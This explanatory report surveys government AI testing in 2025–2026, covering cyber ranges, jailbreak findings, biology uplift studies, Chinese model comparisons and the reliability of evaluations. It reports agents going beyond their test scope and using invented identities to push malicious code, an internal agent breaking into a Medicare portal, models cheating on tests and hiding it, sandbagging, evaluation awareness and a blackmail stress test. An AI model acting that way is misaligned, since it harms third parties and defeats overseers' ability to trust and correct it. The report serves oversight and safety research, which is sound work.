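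Three successes in ten attempts give only a loose estimate of the model's reliability, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But even one complete takeover shows that the model is capable of it. AISI rightly concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulated company had no security staff or defensive software, and if the model set off alarms, this did not count against it.

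The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack that equipment. The institute also limited the amount of text the model could process in each run, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

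OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because, as The Decoder noted, no other model had completed that range.

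### Zero Energy

The institute needed a harder target, so it spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weaknesses planted for the models to find. It followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The aim, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit its own route through such a network.

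On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had done so in every run they completed. The detailed figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
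| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes runs that did not finish, so it may make that model look slightly better than it is.

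As well as applying known hacking tools, the two models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools when needed. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The first was that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, whereas a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would meet refusals and filters. These safeguards give some protection, although the institute has bypassed those of other systems.

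Nobody was defending the network either. This probably matters more, because the median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough that a competent security team might notice the intruder and shut it out. A model that had to stay hidden might also have to work more slowly or give up some routes.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the third condition was an accident, in which a mistake in the setup gave the models more access than the designers had intended. The models still had to work out for themselves how to take control of the network. But the test can't show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. To find out, the institute would have to repeat it with the error corrected.

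Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the best models can take over a carefully configured but unmonitored network. It is much weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night, and it concerns only one network. But many real organisations are less well protected than Zero Energy and have nobody monitoring their networks overnight. For them the main worry is the price, because $168 is less than a professional security tester usually charges for a day.

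The British government is also testing how public bodies can safely use frontier models to protect their own systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes the programme.

### Agents that went beyond their task

One of the institute's most important findings came by accident, when an AI agent in a routine cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations on the internet. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, discovered what the agent was doing, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

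AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope, across ten of 122 runs. The test used seven models to compare two cyber ranges. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

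Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs. That share, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The testers had also made such behaviour more likely by deliberately giving the agents internet access, switching off the developers' cyber filters and never telling the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not be certain when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

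Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so the incident is evidence about their propensity to deceive as well as their capability. It is also more realistic than Apollo Research's 2023 trading demonstration, because the agent tried to fool real people. AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations, where an agent could do no damage. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

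### Safeguards

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a "universal" jailbreak for every system it had tested, meaning a way around the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The answers the institute extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some companies had still made real progress, with the expert effort needed to jailbreak a system in biology rising from ten minutes to more than seven hours, but the progress was uneven. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Companies had put their best defences around biology, and testers usually found it much easier to get answers to other harmful requests. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

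The institute attributed these differences mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences. This is encouraging, since a company with weak safeguards could probably improve them a good deal by copying what its competitors already do.

However, the number of hours an expert needs to break a defence is becoming a less reliable measure of its strength. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, an attacker needs less skill and may be able to replace a day of expert work with computing time.

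A successful jailbreak also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The testers measured whether the model complied with a request, but its answer might still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

### Chemistry and biology

To measure scientific knowledge, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first beat the biologists in 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the biologists had, which works out at roughly 61% of the available marks.

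Models did even better at troubleshooting, where a user describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for help. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. By mid-2025 models could also beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs. This could matter a lot to novices, who may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute was still working on how to check such graders.

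Better answers are useful to a criminal only if they can be acted on, so the institute also asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). The whole range is well above 1, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

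Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one. The AI Security Institute reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence that using the model more helped, because keen volunteers may both ask more questions and work harder. The randomised trial led by Active Site found no significant difference on its core tasks. The two results are compatible if models help with some laboratory tasks much more than with others. Together they suggest that models gave very good advice by 2025, but that it was still unclear how much this advice helped people in the laboratory.

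The models also had clear weaknesses. In a test of biological design, they could find the right pieces of genetic information online but struggled to put them together correctly.

In October 2026 AISI published work on a possible safeguard for open-weight biological models. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI found that this worked and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it.

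### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US centre, then still called CAISI, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that security flaws and censorship could create risks for users and for national security.

In May 2026 CAISI published a more detailed evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had reported results roughly level with those of American models about two months old, but CAISI found the model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

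To combine results from many tests, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations. It treated each model as a pupil with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumed that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The centre estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 tests, then converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving.

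The size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

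The centre had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. DeepSeek did worst on the tests in the first three rows. The software and reasoning tests were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained its model on them. On the last two tests, every model scored close to the maximum, so their scores could differ only slightly. Either or both of these facts could explain why the centre's results contrast with DeepSeek's own report.

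### Did the comparison serve a trade aim?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the centre to compare American models with those of foreign adversaries and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Critics could therefore argue that its evaluations of Chinese models are partly advertisements for American ones. The 2025 evaluation gives this criticism some support because it considered how many people had adopted a model, which is little evidence of safety and would matter much more to a customer choosing between American and Chinese products than to a safety engineer.

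The 2026 evaluation is harder to dismiss. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a result that was awkward for American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the centre's criteria for similar ability and price.

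British tests are a useful check because the British government had less reason to favour American companies. In the summer of 2026 AISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested both models on The Last Ones. The best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

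The British and American estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the leading models are closer than they first appear. It matched a model released five months earlier on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was behind the best models on cyber tasks even then. This evidence makes an overall lag of about eight months plausible, although the American figure also covers science and mathematics.

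The two Chinese models also differed in cost. At list prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

AISI thinks of the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the gap holds, open-weight models could match the Zero Energy results some time in 2027, and no company could withdraw them. But the institute warned that its figures don't show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability, and it had made little effort to draw out the Chinese models' full abilities. In July 2026 it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together with the US centre, and reported that it also trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

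### How much each country has published

NIST announced that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's publications list includes only a handful of evaluations of particular models. The models named in those published since Trump took office are all Chinese: DeepSeek's models, Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

NIST's list also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in mid-August, which suggests that the halt in publishing the press first reported in June 2026 was not complete. The public can still read some of the centre's findings on Chinese models, while its tests of unreleased American models remain private. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since American companies share those models voluntarily and anyone can download the Chinese ones. But it gives readers a lopsided picture, because the government documents the weaknesses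 of foreign models and says almost nothing about domestic ones.

INESIA has published less than the British institute. Its main technical results come from the December 2026 tests on the Linux kernel and a replica of a road tunnel's control system. The tunnel test is the closest French counterpart to Cooling Tower, but their results can't be compared directly because the testers used different systems and tasks.

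### What developers had not already disclosed

The developers publicly acknowledged the risks behind the two most alarming hacking results before those results were published. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills when the British institute published its test. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the relevant threshold in its safety policy, when it launched the model in November, about two weeks before the Zero Energy report. The institute had tested the model before the launch, from 10 to 13 November, and its results supported that rating.

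Independent confirmation is still useful because a company may understate a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make its product look powerful. The institute tested the claim on a network that OpenAI had not designed, and told defenders roughly how long an attack took and what it cost.

Government evaluations added more when a single company could not or would not provide the information. A developer can't usually test its competitors' unreleased models, so the institute was better placed to find that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak. The US centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro contradicted the developer's account of how its model compared with American ones. The private evaluations may contain more such findings, but outsiders cannot count them.

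The July 2026 incident is the clearest case of a government finding something new about how models behave. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, although Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed other incidents of agents taking unauthorised actions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged on the day AISI published its report that the institute and Irregular, a private testing firm, had told it about models going beyond the limits of their tests.

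## How far can the results be trusted?

Test results can be too high or too low, sometimes by a lot. In June 2026 the testing group METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. Based on other scores and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

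Models also try to cheat on government tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When testers asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. So AISI's staff read the records of the tests and use another model to flag suspicious runs. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. But these checks take time, which is scarce when testers have only a week or two before a release.

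### Weak elicitation

Testers can also make a model look less able than it is by limiting how many tokens, or pieces of text, an agent can use to read, reason and type commands. They usually set such a cap, to save money and keep models comparable. Long tasks need more tokens, so the cap cuts off the hardest tasks first.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget affects evaluation results. When AISI raised the cap on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

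Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a fixed cap understates the progress between them. For models released over the previous year, AISI estimated a trend about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

A score that is still rising when the model runs out of tokens should be read as a minimum. AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores against token budgets, and is trying to find the smallest budget at which more tokens stop helping. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice the way it can test a program by running it.

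### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect memorised test questions. The researchers gave four Chinese models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake.

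When the researchers then marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE's average score on 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without seeing them first. Its real ability is probably between the two scores.

The same correction lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's score by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model in the V4 series, did worse in the US centre's evaluation than in DeepSeek's own report. Leakage in the first stage of training is therefore not an obvious explanation for that gap, although later training could have contributed.

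Leakage can happen in later training too. The output of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro included what appeared to be hidden marking rules on 9 of 63 computing tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor. When the researchers used a modified version of 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, though part of that drop may be because the modified tasks were harder.

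Tests can also have bad answer keys. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a standard programming test. Every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI recommended a replacement test, but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken.

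OpenAI proposes that experts write new tests and keep them private, as the British and American bodies already do with some of theirs. This protection is incomplete because testing a closed model usually requires sending the questions to the developer's servers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers, two of them from AISI, collected 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart.

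Each model's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers beat that company's older ones. Models released since can probably do better.

Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. The bias fell sharply when the researchers added a note telling the models that they were in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals to make it less likely to mention being in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. However, a model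 that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may behave the same anyway.

AISI faced this problem when it tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. In the tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to do the work badly on purpose. The testers found no confirmed sabotage. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason in writing, in 36.3% of cases it mentioned that it might be in a test.

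To make the setting more realistic, the testers copied the tools and way of working of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, no model could then reliably distinguish the simulation from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code. The sabotage scenarios still seemed more like tests to the models than real work did. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because hardly anyone outside an AI company asks a model to help retrain its successor.

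Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it. More realistic test environments don't solve that problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model talked about being tested so often.

Evaluators mostly want to see more of what happens inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models' internals to look for deception. With that access, they could repeat Anthropic's experiment themselves. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers also make sure people can still read models' written reasoning. This reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence, since a model may detect a test without writing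 that down.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognised a test for dangerous skills might fail it on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In AISI's tests up to late 2025, models could sometimes do this when told to, but AISI had no evidence of them doing it unprompted, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

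Researchers have found some ways to detect when a model is underperforming on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments that added random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but a model that is deliberately underperforming may improve, presumably because the noise disrupts its tendency to hold back. Researchers have also trained models to perform far below their ability unless the user gives a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password.

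These methods require a copy of the weights or permission to train the model, so a government with ordinary online access can't use them. They have worked on models that researchers trained to underperform, but a model that learned to do so by itself might be harder to expose.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether it has fewer faults or is better at hiding them.

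### The test setting and the world

When the AI Security Institute runs cyber tests with developers' filters switched off, the results are a reasonable guide to what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, but they overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it.

Other features of a test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A skilled attacker can correct an agent when it gets stuck, while testers usually let it run without help. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running the same test with and without safeguards, or with and without a human helper, but each extra condition uses some of the short time available for testing.

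Tests of propensity have a different weakness, because the testers design the scenario. In a study by Anthropic researchers, models resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers saying that they gradually closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best available. He pointed out that the model could still have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had always presented the study as a stress test, not as normal use. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the rate of blackmail in the study can't be used to predict how often a model would attempt it in a real company.

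### Ceiling and floor

Most tests in the national programmes measure the best a model can do. This is usually the right thing to measure for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only one success. But a hospital that wants to use a model needs to know what the model gets right every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google set out to measure the lower limit of AI models' abilities. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

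The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. On that measure, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest scored 18.6%, although it answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on a single try.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got the same question right four times out of four 97.5% of the time, so it nearly always failed the same small set of questions. A buyer could learn to avoid such a weakness more easily than one that appeared at random.

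The exam overstates how often models fail, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the results are less informative about work with text. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is lower than the best models, and they were not tested over 16 tries.

Safeguards also need good worst-case performance. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100, a person who keeps asking may eventually get an answer.

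### Changes after the test

Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, except in one comparison, where they had to use the released version because the snapshot was unavailable. The two versions had behaved very similarly on related measures, which is encouraging, but that evidence comes from one model and a few measures.

The product can also change while its name stays the same. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital whose software still requested the older model would have received answers from the newer one, so any test report on the older model would no longer have applied.

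Testers should record exactly which version they tested and repeat at least a few tests on the version customers receive. OpenAI made this easier for METR by supplying the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as one without safeguards. A developer can also change the filters or tools around a model without changing its weights, so repeating the tests only on release day isn't enough.

### Why a finding of danger is stronger evidence

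A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not look hard enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that finding no failures in the company's own tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose testers start out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, their short test will reveal it half the time. If it doesn't, the test will wrongly suggest that it does 2% of the time, because of cheating or a marking error. By Bayes' rule,

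chance of danger after a positive result = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 86%

chance of danger after a negative result = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 11%

The positive result should leave little doubt that the model has the ability, while the negative one only cuts the chance from 20% to 11%. With a better test that revealed the ability 95% of the time, a negative result would cut it to about 1%. How far a negative result can be trusted therefore depends on the test's chance of finding the danger, which testers rarely know.

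### What testing before release misses

Even if a government tests a model perfectly before its release, it can miss what the developer has already done with it. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it got Medicare's server to carry out its instructions without a password.

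The Australian government disclosed on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after it arrived, a much shorter delay than OpenAI's. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way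 too long’*).

Testing before release could not have prevented this, because the agent was already in use inside OpenAI. A test of hacking skill might have shown that the agent could break into such a portal, but not that it would do so while researching medical spending.

The case also shows how hard it is to judge a company's monitoring from outside. A week after the breach, METR listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal models as a reassuring sign, but OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed what had happened in Australia. METR now recommends that risk assessments ask whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. To answer that, an evaluator needs access to the company's records and monitoring systems as well as its next product.

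Anyone can retrain an open-weight model after its release. If a few good examples can restore an ability that the developer has hidden, testing the published version doesn't show what retrained copies could do. Evaluators can try some retraining themselves before release, but they can't test every altered copy.

Agents also fail in ways too rare for a test to find. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, testers who run 1,000 tasks have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that runs a million tasks a day would have about ten such failures every day. Only monitoring during use is likely to find failures this rare.

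### Could the tests miss a sudden jump?

Government testing works best if models improve gradually, because officials can then prepare for the next step. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to about half that, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. The models also succeeded nearly every time on AISI's longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer measure how much better they had become.

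The length of task that models can do without writing out their reasoning has also jumped. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that it would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* is that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. This matters for testing as well as forecasting, because testers have less to read when a model needs to write less.

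Sceptics can argue that a model might pass a dangerous threshold between one test and the next, with no intermediate model to give warning. AISI, quoted in IT Pro's *AI is getting better at security*, responds that no single result is a precise measure, but that the direction and rapid growth have been consistent across models and methods. For months before Mythos Preview arrived, repeated tests had shown that models were getting better at attacking networks, so governments already had reason to improve their defences.

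The defence is right about the direction of change but weaker about the timing. AISI's later estimate, stated more exactly, is that ability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a government has more than nine months to prepare for a fourfold increase, but it loses that time if one new model brings the whole increase at once. Testers can reduce this risk by building harder tests before they need them and by testing models during development. But AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which is slightly longer than the estimated doubling time.

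## What can a government do when a test finds a danger?

When a government tester finds a danger in a foundation model, it normally tells the developer and relies on the company to fix it. Britain's institute can do little more. The European Commission can fine a developer and demand that it withdraw a model. The US government has no general power to block a model, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market at a few hours' notice.

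### Telling the developer

A private warning works well when the fault is clear and easy to fix. In 2025 the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections seemed to block an attacker from using them. The testers got around those protections by hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It let them control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI wrote that September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

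The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its safeguards, mostly those against biological misuse, and some led to changes in the product and its filters. Anthropic made a larger change after government testers found a universal jailbreak. It restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking attacks one at a time.

These accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored. The accounts also concern undisputed faults that engineers could fix without giving up a product. Testers will find it harder to get a company to act when it thinks the finding is trivial, or when the fix would delay a launch while competitors go ahead.

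Testers also can't give a timely warning about a model they haven't seen. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and told *Time* that the British institute got access only after the release. In August the magazine reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking a safety promise made at the previous year's AI summit in Seoul, though the politicians could do little more than embarrass the company.

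Outsiders rarely hear about such disputes. An institute that publicly complains about late or partial access may get less access next time, so the known cases probably understate the problem.

### Who the testers answer to

Government testers depend on the companies for staff and computing power as well as access. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as its dispute with Washington ended, to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government tests. This should improve the tests, since the company's engineers know how to get the most out of their model. It also means the government relies on the company's staff and computers to judge the company's product.

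Political direction is a separate problem. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sets the centre's aims and also signed the order that took Anthropic's models off the market. If the centre's staff had concluded that the models were safe enough, they would have had to contradict the head of their department.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether either kind of pressure has affected a result. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that combining these roles leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. Other agencies also help set the threshold, but the director makes the final decision on each model.

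Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers, which would make them more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early, because a power company that is left out currently has no way to know why.

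### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and the government had not objected.

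On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. By about 10 p.m. Fable 5's users had lost access.

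According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the export controls required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

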